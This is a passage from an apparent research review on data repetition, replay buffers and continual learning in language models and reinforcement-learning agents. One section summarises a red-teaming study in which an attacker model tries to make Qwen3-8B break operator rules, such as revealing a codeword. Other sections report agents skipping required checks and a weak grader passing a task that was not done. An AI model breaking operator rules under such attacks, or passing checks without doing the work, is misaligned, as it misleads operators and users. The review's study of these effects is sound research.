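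In this comparison the single-pass model has ten times as much text, so the result supports training for one epoch for a developer who can easily get more data. A developer with only 45 million tokens needs a comparison between stopping after one pass and continuing to train on the same tokens.

Researchers became more interested in repetition when they expected good text to run out. In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained T5 models, which fill in missing words, on about 34 billion tokens that were either all different or a set of 134 million repeated 256 times. Repetition reduced T5-Base's accuracy on missing words from 64.6% to 61.7%, and its score on a reading test after fine-tuning from 90.0 to 88.1. Repetition hurt larger models more. T5-XL did worse with 134 million unique tokens than the smaller T5-Large did with 537 million. Dropout, which randomly switches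 off parts of the network during training, helped, but using Wikipedia instead of general web text did not.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found much less harm at low numbers of epochs. They trained a model with 8.7 billion weights four times on 44 billion tokens. Its validation loss, measured on text kept out of training, was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion tokens. From more than 400 training runs, they derived a formula for *D*′, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

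*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and *R*\* is a constant that they estimate at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Equivalent amount of fresh text | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 *U* | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.72 *U* | 0.91 |
| 16 | 10.5 *U* | 0.63 |
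| 64 | 15.8 *U* | 0.23 |

*D*′ never exceeds 16 *U*, however long training continues. Under the formula, extra epochs also never increase the loss, but Muennighoff and colleagues note that it underestimates the loss of runs that got worse partway through, such as those trained for 44 epochs.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that repetition often does harm when a model has little text for its size. They compared repeated training with a single pass over the same text, and with a single pass over fresh text of the same total length, counting repeats. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had the first comparison ended worse than the single pass.

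The first comparison also gives the value of a repeated token without a fitted formula. If two passes over 100 million tokens give the same loss as one pass over 190 million, the 100 million repeated tokens replaced 90 million fresh ones, so each was worth 0.9 fresh tokens. In models with 23 to 361 million weights, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value fell with further epochs, reaching one half after four to five epochs when training used up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten when it used 300.

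Compared with fresh text, the extra loss from repetition depended mainly on one quantity:

*z* = *R* × *N* ÷ *U*, and extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × *z*^1.07

where *N* is the number of weights. The loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Repetition therefore costs more when the model is large and the dataset is small. This largely explains why the two 2023 studies seem to disagree. For the 8.7-billion-weight model trained for four epochs, *z* is about 0.6 and the predicted extra loss is only 0.01. For T5-Large trained 256 times on 134 million tokens, *z* is about 1,500, far beyond the range in which Chai and Xiong fitted the formula. With unique text held at one billion tokens, they found the lowest loss after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million weights and after about four for one with two billion.

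Chai and Xiong's models are small, and they trained them without weight decay, a common technique that reduces the harm from repetition. The exact numbers may therefore not hold for commercial models. But a company with a log of user interactions faces the same choice between training on the data once and repeating it, and in these experiments the second pass was nearly as useful as new data.

### What an exposure leaves behind

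The effect of repeating data also depends on how far apart the repeats are. Chai and Xiong divided a billion tokens into blocks and trained models of 59 to 511 million weights on them in different orders. One order went through all the blocks before starting again. Another repeated each block several times in a row and never returned to it. Both orders used every token equally often, but the consecutive repeats raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the blocks within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

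If a stream learner makes several updates on each attempt before discarding it, the repeats are consecutive, whereas a large replay buffer spreads them out. The two designs could therefore give quite different results even if they use each attempt in the same number of gradient updates. The pretraining experiment doesn't show how large the difference would be for an already trained model.

Chai and Xiong also measured how much lower the model's loss was on text it had trained on than on unseen text. Consecutive repetition almost removed this gap, even though the model had trained on each block several times in a row. Training on later blocks may have overwritten most of what the repeats had added.

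One exposure to a text can lower a model's loss on it without making the model able to recall it, so a user would notice no change. Suppose a fact ends in a name of five tokens, and one exposure raises the model's probability for each token from 0.1 to 0.3. The loss on the name falls by about 1.1 per token, which is easy to measure. But the probability of producing the whole name rises only from 0.00001 to 0.0024, so the model would still fail almost every test of the fact. If further exposures raised each token's probability to 0.9, the model would produce the name 59% of the time.

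To test memory directly, researchers would insert an invented fact into the training data a known number of times, continue training on other text, and measure at intervals both the probability the model assigns to the fact and its ability to recall it. The gap in loss cannot replace this test, because it averages over a whole dataset and doesn't show how quickly the effect of one exposure fades.

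### Epochs in fine-tuning

The formula for *z* fails for fine-tuning. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with eight billion weights on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. For a second epoch, *z* is 1,600 and the formula predicts an extra loss of 54 bits per byte, which is absurd because guessing every byte at random gives a loss of only 8 bits per byte. A pretrained model starts with most of what it needs to predict the examples, so developers have to find the right number of epochs through experiments on fine-tuning.

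O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. They trained separate versions for one, two, four and eight epochs, both with LoRA adapters and with full fine-tuning. In every case, validation loss was lowest by about two epochs and then rose, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. A developer who relied on validation loss would stop at about two epochs, but an automated judge of the models' answers rated the eight-epoch versions as good or better.

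Loss and quality can diverge because loss penalizes confidence in one acceptable wording when the reference answer uses another. Suppose two wordings are equally good and equally common in the reference answers. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, while a model that gives one 0.99 and the other 0.01 has an average loss of 2.31, although everything it writes is still acceptable. Training for extra epochs can make a model overconfident in this way.

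The judge's ratings also need some caution, because each training answer was refined until it passed an evaluation that used the same criteria as the judge. A model that fits these examples closely may be learning the judge's criteria. O'Neill and colleagues therefore tested the models on IFEval, a benchmark of general instructions that a program can check, such as length limits. IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half the cases. In the worst case, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on customer support, the score was 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Models trained with LoRA adapters lost about as much as those trained with full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that this loss of general ability should limit the number of epochs, because neither the judge's ratings nor the validation loss gives a good reason to continue past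 two.

Some of the damage may come from the learning rate, or step size, rather than from repetition. Training software usually lowers this rate toward the end of a run. O'Neill and colleagues kept it constant in a single eight-epoch run. The validation loss was nearly the same as with the usual schedule, but the IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39. A model that learns continuously has no planned end at which to lower the rate, so it could lose general ability even if it used each example only once.

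New examples were clearly better than repeated ones. O'Neill and colleagues compared training on 5,000 examples with training on 10,000 for half as many epochs, which kept the number of example passes equal. The larger set gave a lower validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Even with a larger dataset, four epochs were still worse than the better of one or two.

These results may not apply to models that learn long chains of reasoning, which O'Neill and colleagues leave for later work. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* argues for repeating data when training such models. A rule of two epochs is therefore reasonable for short commercial tasks like these four, but not for fine-tuning in general.

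### Hundreds of updates from one problem

Repeating a prompt is different, because the model writes new text each time. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, took this to the extreme by training on a single prompt. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an attempt, and a separate teacher model supplies its own probability for every token. The advantage of a token is

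ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.69 and the update makes the token more likely. With a teacher probability of 0.1 instead, the advantage is −1.1 and the update makes the token less likely.

The student, with 1.5 billion weights, made 64 new attempts at one mathematics problem before each update. After 300 updates, or 19,200 attempts, its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks had risen from 59.1% to 68.5%. Training on the full set of about 17,000 problems gave 69.8%. The difference grew with longer training, and after 1,000 updates accuracy was 68.4% with the single problem and 72.1% with the full set. In another experiment, training on 16 problems chosen for their variety worked as well as training on the full set.

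Fu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the student's own text. They sorted the points that the student reaches in its reasoning into 200 clusters. Attempts at one problem covered 71.5% of the clusters covered when training on the full set, and attempts at sixteen varied problems covered 98.9%. The teacher can correct the student at each of these points, whatever the original problem was.

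The problem contributed little. One that the student never solved worked about as well as one it always solved, and even an empty prompt that only started the student reasoning came close to the full set. The student must therefore have learned mostly from the teacher, and the experiment doesn't show that one user interaction contains enough information to improve a model this much.

Fu and colleagues also tested reusing attempts by storing 64 from the untrained student and training on them in every update instead of collecting new ones. Accuracy rose for about 200 updates and then stopped rising. Accuracy was lower when they filled the same batch by repeating fewer distinct attempts.

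GRPO, with a right-or-wrong reward, gained less than half as much over 1,000 updates on the same problem. Its signal disappears as the model learns to solve the problem, because more and more groups contain only successes and so provide no signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all eight attempts in a group get the same reward is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. That is 0.8% when *p* is 0.5, 43% when it is 0.9, and 92% when it is 0.99. The teacher's signal lasts longer because a correct attempt can still differ from what the teacher would have written. It fades only as the student comes to resemble the teacher, which also limits how much the student can learn.

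A deployed model usually has no better teacher to learn from. If it learns through SDPO, it gets a signal only while feedback still changes its own predictions. Training on one problem may therefore not keep improving it for as long as in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

### Learning that discards each sample

Outside language models, researchers have studied learners that use each sample once and then discard it. Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, trained a small network to classify numbers as positive or negative. The correct labels swapped every ten steps, and the network received the time as an input so it could learn when they would swap. It reached the lowest possible error after about 250 samples when it could train repeatedly on stored samples, but needed nearly ten times as many when it updated once on each new sample.

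Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, can fail to learn when data is not reused. Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) call this the stream barrier in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*. They reduced the stored experience of three standard methods, DQN, PPO and SAC, to a single transition, which is one action and its immediate result. Across 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, the methods typically performed close to the level of random actions, even with the best of 30 settings chosen for each task. Performance recovered when they restored the large stores and batch updates, but small and moderate stores were often not enough.

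A batch averages many samples, so one extreme sample has little effect, whereas a streaming learner applies its full effect to the weights. Elsayed and colleagues therefore developed Stream-X, a set of changes that makes single-sample updates safer. It rescales observations and rewards to a standard range, keeps the signals inside the network on a similar scale, and starts most connections at zero so that learning about one situation interferes less with others. It also limits the size of each update. For a weight with proposed change *u*, the rule is

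*v* = the larger of β × (previous *v*) and |*u*|

actual change = α × *u*/(*v* + ε)

where β is below 1, α is the step size and ε is a tiny constant. Because *v* is at least as large as |*u*|, no weight can move by more than α in one update. An ordinary gradient update would move a weight 1,000 times as far if the proposed change were 1,000 times as large.

The learners also keep an eligibility trace, a fading sum of earlier gradients, so that a reward can reinforce the actions that led to it. If the trace fades by a factor of 0.8 at each step, a gradient from ten steps ago has 11% of its original weight. Stream-X therefore discards the raw experience but keeps a summary of the recent gradients computed from it.

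With one setting per method for all tasks, Stream-X often performed about as well as methods that store experience, though results for individual games varied. In an earlier version of the work, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates*, Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood report that the streaming method scored 225 on the game Breakout, compared with 385 for DQN with its buffer and 2 for DQN with a single transition. On Enduro, the streaming method scored 1,156 and DQN with its buffer scored 729.

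The earlier version also claims that streaming can match the sample efficiency of batch methods, but Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, still call streaming "severely sample-inefficient". To learn more from each transition, they also train the network to predict its own internal description of what will happen next, which improved scores in most of their experiments. Their method keeps a handful of recent states, so it is slightly less strict than pure streaming. According to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), some robot skills, such as walking on four legs, remain inefficient to learn from scratch in a stream.

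Language models may be less affected by the stream barrier. They start from pretrained weights instead of random ones, and a single attempt can contain thousands of tokens, whose gradients partly average out. But those tokens all come from one attempt at one task, and an error in its reward affects all of them. So limiting the size of each update is a sensible precaution for language models too, though the Atari results cannot show how strict the limit should be.

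### When the data goes out of date

The experiments on epochs in language models all draw training and test examples from the same source, so an example from the first pass is as relevant at the end of training as at the beginning. The finding that a second epoch helps almost as much as fresh data therefore doesn't account for the harm of training again on outdated examples, which the tracking problem illustrates.

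Bai and colleagues' labels change in a fixed pattern, and the network is given the time. An old sample remains a correct example of the label at that time, so training on it again is safe. Recording dates alone would not make old data safe for an assistant to reuse, because a software library doesn't change its interface on a regular schedule.

Elsayed and colleagues tested an irregularity closer to this, using a simulated robot on a floor that alternated between different levels of friction. Their streaming method repeatedly recovered after the changes and did better than PPO and SAC, which learn from stored experience. This result is consistent with the idea that old data becomes harmful when conditions change, but it does not prove it, because the methods also differ in how they compute and limit their updates.

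To isolate the effect of reuse, researchers would have to run the same learner on the same changing stream and vary only how many times it trains on each attempt and how long it keeps old attempts. They would also have to score the learner on every task before it trains on that task.

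## Simulated deployments: models updated along a stream of tasks

A deployed model has to attempt each task before it can learn from it, and none of the experiments on data reuse tests a language model under that condition. Four studies from 2026 come closer. Their models have between 1.7 and 9 billion weights, work through tasks or games, and learn from the results without human demonstrations. The table shows how many attempts each design allows, what it keeps, what it changes, and who or what judges each attempt.

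| Study | Attempts per task | What it keeps | What it changes | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallah and colleagues | 1 | Recent responses, in a replay buffer | A LoRA adapter | A program that checks rules |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | 32 or 48 | Past attempts, in the prompt | The prompt, a LoRA adapter or both | The grader of each benchmark |
| *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* | 1 per game, with 1,280 or 6,400 games per round | Written lessons and game positions | The model's weights | None; the model interprets the game's text |
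| *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* | 1 to answer, then about 80 for training | 20 trained vectors for each problem | Only those vectors | A majority vote of the model's own attempts, and a separate verifier |

### One conversation per scenario

Fallah and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to keep following its operator's rules under attack. Each of their 100 scenarios has a system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before any user arrives. The prompt contains several rules, such as answering in formal English or never revealing a codeword. A second model plays a hostile user who tries to make Qwen3-8B break a rule. It can send up to three messages, is told after each one whether the attack worked, and stops once it succeeds. Before this training, Qwen3-8B kept its rules 54.3% of the time against a single message, 27.2% against three and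 16.1% against five.

With one conversation per scenario, GRPO has no group of attempts to compare, so the study uses three methods that don't need one. REINFORCE++ normalizes rewards across responses to different scenarios. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction. If the critic predicts 0.3 and the actual reward is 1, the advantage is +0.7. SDPO relies on its teacher, here a slowly updated copy of the model, instead of a numerical standard.

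For comparison, the study includes in-context learning. After each scenario, the software added the attacker's messages, the outcomes and the feedback to the system prompt, and dropped the oldest records once the prompt reached 20,000 tokens. The results are averages over nine runs:

| Method | Success on scenarios still to come | Final success on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2% |
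| In-context learning | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The final scores favor the methods that train the model, because by then it has seen every scenario. Success on scenarios the model has not yet seen is closer to what a new user would experience. That score mostly reflects early versions of the model, since the copy saved after 20 scenarios is tested on four later groups and the copy saved after 80 on only one. On average, the copies behind the 61.2% had trained on just 40 scenarios, so self-distillation learned quickly as well as effectively.

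Some of this speed may come from the feedback. After a failure, the SDPO teacher's feedback states that the user's message was an adversarial attack and that system instructions take absolute priority over user requests. This advice applies to every scenario in the stream, so the updates may mostly have trained the model to follow a general instruction that the researchers wrote. Testing a frozen model with only that instruction in its prompt would show how much the instruction contributes. The in-context version also received feedback, but mixed with the text of earlier attacks, which may have weakened its resistance to new ones. Fallah and colleagues argue instead that the in-context version failed because the defender must keep every rule, when breaking one is enough for the attacker, and because new scenarios combine rules in ways that earlier examples don't cover.

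They also tuned each method's learning rate and other settings by hand in trial runs before the main experiment. A learning rate that was too high ruined the model within one or two groups of 20 scenarios, and one that was too low left it almost unchanged. An operator can't replay a real stream to find the right value, so a first deployment might do considerably worse than these results.

### How long a stored attempt stays useful

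Most reinforcement learning for language models uses an attempt for a few updates and then discards it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that developers can do this because generating a new attempt takes only some computing time. For a deployed agent, a new attempt requires a new request from a user, so developers have much more reason to store old ones.

Fallah and colleagues keep each response until the model has gone through a set number of updates, the age limit. They report final success for four limits:

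| Age limit, in updates | REINFORCE++ | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 52.1% |
| 25 | 43.9% | 68.4% |
| 50 | collapsed | 75.2% |

Age is not the same as the number of gradient uses. Each update draws *M* responses at random from the *B* in the buffer, so any one response has a chance of *M*/*B* of taking part. With an age limit of *A*,

expected uses ≈ *A* × *M* ÷ *B*

In this study, *M* is 32 and the buffer holds up to 512 responses. With an age limit of 25, a response would be used about 1.6 times if the buffer were full, but 25 times if it held only 32 responses, the minimum for an update.

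The real number of uses per response must be toward the high end, because the buffer could never fill up. After every 20 scenarios, training continues until fewer than 32 responses remain, and the next 20 scenarios add at most 60, so the buffer holds at most 91 responses. An age limit of 25 therefore means each response is used roughly 9 to 25 times, and a limit of 50 means roughly 18 to 50 times.

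This leaves two possible reasons for the collapse of REINFORCE++ at 50: the responses were older, and the model had trained on the same few responses about twice as often. Doubling the age limit while halving the batch would help to separate them, since the model would train on each response the same number of times.

Using old responses can do harm, because small changes in token probabilities compound over a long response. Suppose updates have made every token of an old response 1% more probable. A response of 70 tokens is then twice as probable as when the model wrote it, and one of 1,000 tokens is about 21,000 times as probable. The REINFORCE++ version in this study multiplies the probability ratios for all the tokens and caps the result at 2, so for long responses the correction soon stops reflecting how much the model has changed.

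Other work on replay supports the concern. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that language models drift far faster during training than the smaller systems replay was developed for. *Buffer Matters* (2026) attributes instability to batches that mix responses from many versions of the model. *ReFlow* (2026), however, reports that stored samples can make gradients less noisy, but warns that they may also bias training.

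*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes stored attempts above a certain age and adds others to a batch of fresh attempts without replacing any of them. The method favors stored attempts with large advantages, positive or negative. It worked better than ordinary GRPO and simple replay with three sizes of model on five mathematics benchmarks. A model that gets one attempt per task can use the age limit, but it has few fresh attempts to balance the old ones.

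SDPO still worked with an age limit of 50, which Fallah and colleagues attribute to its slowly changing teacher. Replay explains only part of SDPO's lead over REINFORCE++, because SDPO with an age limit of 1 still did slightly better than REINFORCE++ at its best age limit.

### Many attempts per task, scored before learning

Mirtaheri and colleagues, at Apple and the University of California San Diego, built each stream from tasks that share an environment. Depending on the stream, Qwen3.5-9B fixes bugs in one code repository (22 tasks), manages files through the programming interfaces (APIs) of a set of apps (21), measures temperatures and melting points in a simulated laboratory (22), or repairs queries to a financial database (44). Facts the model discovers about the repository or database in one task can help it with the next.

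Only the first round of 16 attempts on each task counts toward the score. SDPO has three rounds per task and the other methods have two, because the software allowed SDPO only one update per round. GRPO makes eight updates per task and SDPO makes three, so the comparison is between complete procedures and doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rules.

For in-context learning, the software replays whole earlier attempts in the prompt, including what the environment returned, up to about 76,000 tokens. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried four policies. The software kept either the best attempt from every round or successful attempts only, and when the space was full it either dropped the oldest attempts or stopped adding new ones. The policy with the highest average kept only successes and stopped adding when full. The table shows success rates averaged over five task orders:

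| Method | Code | Files | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Best in-context policy | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Best in-context policy with SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Best in-context policy with GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

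In-context learning produced by far the largest gain of any single method. The further gain from GRPO is less certain. Adding GRPO to the best in-context policy raised success in 14 of the 20 streams and lowered it in five, four of which consisted of file tasks. If each stream had an even chance of improving, at least 14 of 20 would improve about 6% of the time. GRPO helped more under the policy that also kept failed attempts and stopped adding when full, where it raised mean success by 6.3 points and improved all 20 streams.

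Mirtaheri and colleagues tested which component produced the improvement by removing either the adapter or the stored attempts from the final agents of one task order. On the code tasks, an agent that had kept both failed and successful attempts solved 43.8% with both components, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the stored attempts alone. On the file tasks, the adapter alone did worse than the untrained model, and the stored attempts provided most of the benefit. The agents had already seen all these tasks, so some of the effect may be memorization. When the agents moved to a different environment, their stored attempts improved success on code tasks but reduced it on file tasks.

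### When experience replaces checking

Stored attempts save the model from looking up the same facts again. On the file tasks, the in-context agent soon consulted the API documentation almost never, and its success rate rose. But it also skipped checks that each new task requires. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repaired query without first running any query of its own. In the last task of one stream, it did this in all 16 attempts, while the frozen model and the GRPO model ran a query every time.

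Adding GRPO restored much of this checking. Under the policy that kept failures and stopped adding when full, the share of database attempts with a trial query fell early in the stream and then recovered toward the frozen model's level. The agent still made few repeated lookups in the other environments. The last task in one file-system stream was to split a $119 electricity bill four ways by sending payment requests to three roommates. In one attempt, the in-context agent requested $31.25 from each roommate instead of $29.75 and submitted without checking. In an attempt with GRPO, the agent calculated the right amount and read back all three requests before submitting. The in-context agent passed in 10 of 16 attempts, and the agent with GRPO passed in all 16.

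SDPO did not bring the checks back as consistently. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest this is because its teacher has already seen a successful attempt or feedback on a failed one. A model with that information has less need to explore, and a student that imitates it may stop exploring even though it lacks the information. GRPO reinforces whatever led to success, including any checks along the way. This explanation is a hypothesis, because the study did not test whether forcing or preventing checks changed the success rate.

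Weak graders may also fail to reward a model for checking. In one laboratory task, the model had to melt chocolate, measure its temperature and choose a box based on the result. The frozen model passed in one attempt without heating the chocolate.

### Why the two studies disagree

Self-distillation did far better than in-context learning against the attacker in one study, but far worse in the four shared environments in the other. In both studies, the weaker method ended below the untrained model. The published numbers make some explanations for this reversal unlikely.

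SDPO led in-context learning by 61.2% to 28.3% even on scenarios the model had not yet met, so the difference does not come from testing on old tasks. A shortage of attempts cannot explain SDPO's poor result on the stream of 22 tasks either, because it had over 1,000 attempts there and at most 300 responses in the adversarial stream. Replay made SDPO much better in the adversarial study, but SDPO beat the untrained model there even with an age limit of 1, so the lack of replay is unlikely to be the whole reason it failed in the other study.

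SDPO's failure also came mainly from the file tasks, where it lost 12.9 points. It gained more than three points on both the code and laboratory tasks, and barely changed on the database tasks. Without the file tasks, its average would have been above the frozen model's.

The type of task is a more promising explanation. A prompt can easily hold facts about a repository or an API, and those facts remain true from one task to the next. In the adversarial stream, the rules change with every scenario, but the habit of putting the operator's instructions above the user's carries over. The four environments provide a partial test of this explanation. On the database tasks, where in-context learning helped least, GRPO alone did as well as the best in-context policy. But the database stream is also twice as long as the others and allows only five turns per attempt, so the type of task may not be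 the cause.

The prompts also differed. In the adversarial study, the prompt contained past attacks and feedback but none of the model's own responses, and it had about a quarter as much space. The choice of past attempts can matter a great deal. On the file tasks, keeping only successes instead of the best attempt from every round raised the success rate from 62.6% to 78.2% when the software stopped adding attempts once the prompt was full. Neither study tested whether examples of successful defenses would have helped against the attacker.

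The studies also differ in their feedback and the makeup of their batches, and the effects of these differences are untested. In the adversarial study, the feedback gives a rule that applies to every later scenario. In the Apple study, SDPO's teacher is usually given a successful attempt at the same task or a count of passed tests, which may help little with the next task. Each update in the Apple study uses 16 attempts at a single task, whereas the adversarial study's replay buffer mixes responses from many scenarios. In the pretraining experiments described earlier, consecutive repetition did far more harm than spaced repetition, and something similar might happen here.

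Finally, each study used one model, and only the model in the adversarial study wrote out its reasoning before answering. To find the cause, researchers could run SDPO with replay and one attempt per task in the four shared environments, then add each type of feedback. In the same experiment, they could give the adversarial defender a prompt filled with its own successes.

### Lessons written down before training

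Ye, Dong and colleagues tested their method, which trains written lessons into the weights, on two grid games that the models play without knowing the rules. The player has to reach a goal without falling into a hole in Frozen Lake, and push a box onto a target in Sokoban. After each move, the game returns an updated map and a short description of the result, but no score.

In each round of learning, the model first reads 15 to 50 of its games in sequence and writes down possible rules and strategies. Then a frozen copy of the model, with these lessons in its prompt, acts as the teacher. The student is given a position from a stored game, but not the lessons, and writes the next move. Training brings the student's token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student never has to finish the game, so the training server needs no access to the user's environment.

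A four-billion-weight model initially solved 7.5% of Sokoban puzzles. Putting raw records of past games in its prompt raised this to 10.9%, but training on those records raised it only to 7.8%. Putting lessons in the prompt instead raised it to 18.2%, and training on the lessons raised it to 21.4%. On Frozen Lake, a smaller model improved from 7.3% to 31.1% with lessons from its own games, but only to 22.7% with lessons from a larger model's games. Ye, Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies may have been beyond the smaller model's abilities.

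The deployed version is updated every 1,280 or 6,400 games, so the design is far from a single pass over tasks. Frozen Lake also has little variety. If the start and goal are always in opposite corners, as in the game's original instructions, there are only 21 ways to place two holes on the 3 × 3 grid. In that case, the model must have seen the same maps many times during training, and the 128 test maps must contain many duplicates. The Sokoban result is better evidence that the lessons carry over to new situations.

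No grader checks the lessons, and the published examples contain a serious mistake. On the Sokoban map, X marks the box that the player has to push, but the model's lessons describe it as an obstacle and tell the player to walk to the target. Success may have risen anyway because the lessons also recommend checking that each move is legal. A lesson can therefore raise the score while giving the model false information about its environment.

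*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests lessons before an agent reuses them on later tasks. After an informative event, a small auxiliary model writes a lesson that states when it applies, what to do and what should happen as a result. The agent can use the lesson immediately for the rest of the current task, but the software hides it on later tasks until its predictions have come true in enough other episodes. The agent's weights never change.

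With a 35-billion-weight Qwen model, this agent succeeded on 57.8% of web tasks, compared with 25.0% without learning, 32.9% with supervised fine-tuning and 37.9% with TTRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards answers matching the majority of the model's own answers. On simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 88.1% of the time, compared with 73.5% for TTRL. However, the learning agent met each task five times, so these averages include repeat visits and are weaker evidence of performance in a single pass.

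### One small memory for each problem

In *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi tested a stricter stream of mathematics problems, in which the model never sees a correct answer. After the model answers a problem, there are ten updates, and it makes eight attempts at the problem before each one. Attempts that reach the majority answer receive a reward of 1 and the others 0, and GRPO uses these rewards for training.

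Training adjusts only a soft prompt, 20 vectors placed before the problem where the embeddings of ordinary words would go, and leaves the model and any shared adapter unchanged. For the Llama model in the study, these vectors contain about 80,000 numbers, equal to 0.001% of the number of weights in the model (eight billion). Each problem gets its own soft prompt, which also limits forgetting. When a new problem arrives, the software finds the most similar stored memory and has the model answer both with and without it. If the answers differ, the verifier, a separate model trained to judge mathematical reasoning, picks one.

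Dorovatas and colleagues compare this stream with offline TTRL, which trains all the model's weights on the full set of test problems without their answers. It makes 10, 30 or 80 passes through the problems, depending on the benchmark. The table also includes a control in which the original model answers twice and the verifier chooses between the two answers. The ranges cover two ways of finding a similar memory.

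| Model and benchmark | Original model | Two answers and verifier | Memory and verifier | Offline TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH500 | 45% | not reported | 50.7–51.4% | 45.6% |
| Llama, AMC23 | 20% | 25% | 23.3–26% | 27.5% |
| Llama, AIME24 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 6.7–7.8% | 10% |
| Qwen, MATH500 | 67% | not reported | 72.5–72.6% | 67.2% |
| Qwen, AMC23 | 50% | 57% | 56–62.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen, AIME24 | 10% | 16% | 12–13% | 20% |

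One visit per problem appears to beat ten on MATH500, but the verifier may explain much of this. In the four comparisons that include the control, the control averages 25.6%, and the two versions with memories average 25.2% and 26.7%. The memories therefore added little beyond a second answer and a good verifier. AMC23 and AIME24 also have only 40 and 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 2.5 or 3.3 points. MATH500 would be a much better test, but it lacks the control.

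The offline training was also weak on MATH500, where ten passes of GRPO over the test problems, using the correct answers, raised Llama's score only from 45% to 47%. A comparison with such a small gain doesn't show that a single pass is generally better than repeated training.

Putting raw examples in the prompt helped little here. Showing Llama the most similar earlier problem and its solution raised its MATH500 score only from 45% to 46.3%, and the same method lowered Qwen's AMC23 score from 50% to 38.3%. Dorovatas and colleagues conclude that stored reasoning is too specific to transfer. The large benefits that Mirtaheri and colleagues found suggest that transfer depends on what the tasks have in common. Two competition problems may share only general technique, whereas two bugs in the same repository share many facts.

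*No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the text of its current task while it is still working, without judging whether the attempt succeeded. This helps when the text contains new information. When the model gets stuck, however, it keeps writing similar text, and training on that text makes further repetition more likely. The method therefore reduces the influence of word sequences that appeared in earlier updates. Success rose by up to 5.0 points on household tasks and 4.9 on code repairs, mainly where the model could already do the work but tended to go off track in long tasks.

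## Forgetting as the stream moves on

A model can keep improving on the tasks it is about to meet while getting worse at those it has already done. This happens because all tasks share the same weights. Let *g*₁ be the gradient of the loss on an old task and *g*₂ the gradient on a new one. A small update for the new task, with step size η, also changes the loss on the old one:

change in old task's loss ≈ −η × (*g*₁ · *g*₂)

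The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the model has two weights, with *g*₁ = (1, 1), *g*₂ = (1, −3) and η = 0.1. The new task's loss falls by about 1, and the old task's loss rises by about 0.2. If the model has already learned the old task as well as it can, *g*₁ is zero and a tiny step barely raises the old task's loss. The increase then grows with the square of the distance the weights move, and it grows fastest in the directions that matter most to the old task.

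Multi-epoch training repeats old examples, so later updates restore some of what the model forgot. In a strict single pass, the model never sees those examples again, and it recovers an old skill only if a later task happens to need it.

### Measuring what a model has lost

Researchers commonly define forgetting on a task as the best past score minus the final score. Suppose a model learns tasks A, B and C in that order, with these success rates on separate test questions:

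| Time of test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| After A | 70% | 35% | 45% |
| After B | 60% | 65% | 40% |
| After C | 50% | 62% | 75% |

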